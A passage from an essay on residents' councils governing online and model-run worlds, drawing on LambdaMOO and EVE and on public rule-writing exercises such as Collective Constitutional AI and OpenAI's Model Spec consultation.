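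If the council has the power of execution, it holds a key that the deletion program requires, and it has its own backups and bank account. It can archive the houses after a year and restore them when their owners return. The company could still move the world to new servers that don't need the key, much as one account holder could sell the CDS's land. But the council could offer to settle the matter by paying the $5,000 a month, which comes to 12.5 cents per resident. Its members would then have to persuade residents to contribute, and might find that most residents don't care about empty houses.

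### How well the comparison holds

The residents of these worlds were mostly customers who could leave, which people who live under a government, or whose landlord or employer uses an AI model, often cannot do. This difference limits the comparison. Without the threat of cancelled subscriptions, residents' advice would probably achieve less than it did in EVE. The comparison holds better for future game worlds, where residents will still be customers.

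The stakes were also low. Nobody lost a home or a livelihood because LambdaMOO's ballots stopped being binding, and people may have neglected politics there because so little depended on it. With more at stake, residents might vote in greater numbers, hire professionals and go to court. But an operator would also have more to lose by keeping its promises. LambdaMOO's wizards took back control of a free text game because running it had become unpleasant, so a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk is unlikely to accept residents' decisions more readily.

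A stronger objection is that there are only a handful of cases, and they are not a fair sample. Operators chose to set up these bodies, enthusiasts joined them, and founders or participants wrote much of their history. Councils that failed in their first month may have left no records. The cases therefore cannot show how often a residents' council works. They are more useful as a list of things that can go wrong, because one example is enough to show that an estate owner's account can become indispensable or that a two-thirds rule can block a needed reform.

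### Asking the public to write a model's rules

AI companies have tried to avoid self-selection by recruiting people to comment on how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a small model to follow it.

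About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic did not adopt the public's principles as a whole for its main product, but it later added one of them, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

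In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some of the passages people disagreed with and declined to change others.

Both exercises gave the public advisory power. The companies chose the questions, decided which suggestions were usable and carried out the ones they liked. For example, Anthropic's organisers removed statements they considered technically infeasible, much as LambdaMOO's wizards did when vetting petitions.

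The method would still suit a model-run world in some ways. A random sample of residents needs no election campaign, and an alliance with 20% of the accounts would get roughly 20% of the places, not three seats out of ten. Taking part also requires an afternoon instead of a year. But none of the participants in these experiments had the job of checking whether the finished model followed the rules they had approved. A world could use a random sample to write its rules and a smaller, paid council to read the logs, hear appeals and tell residents when the model had broken the rules.
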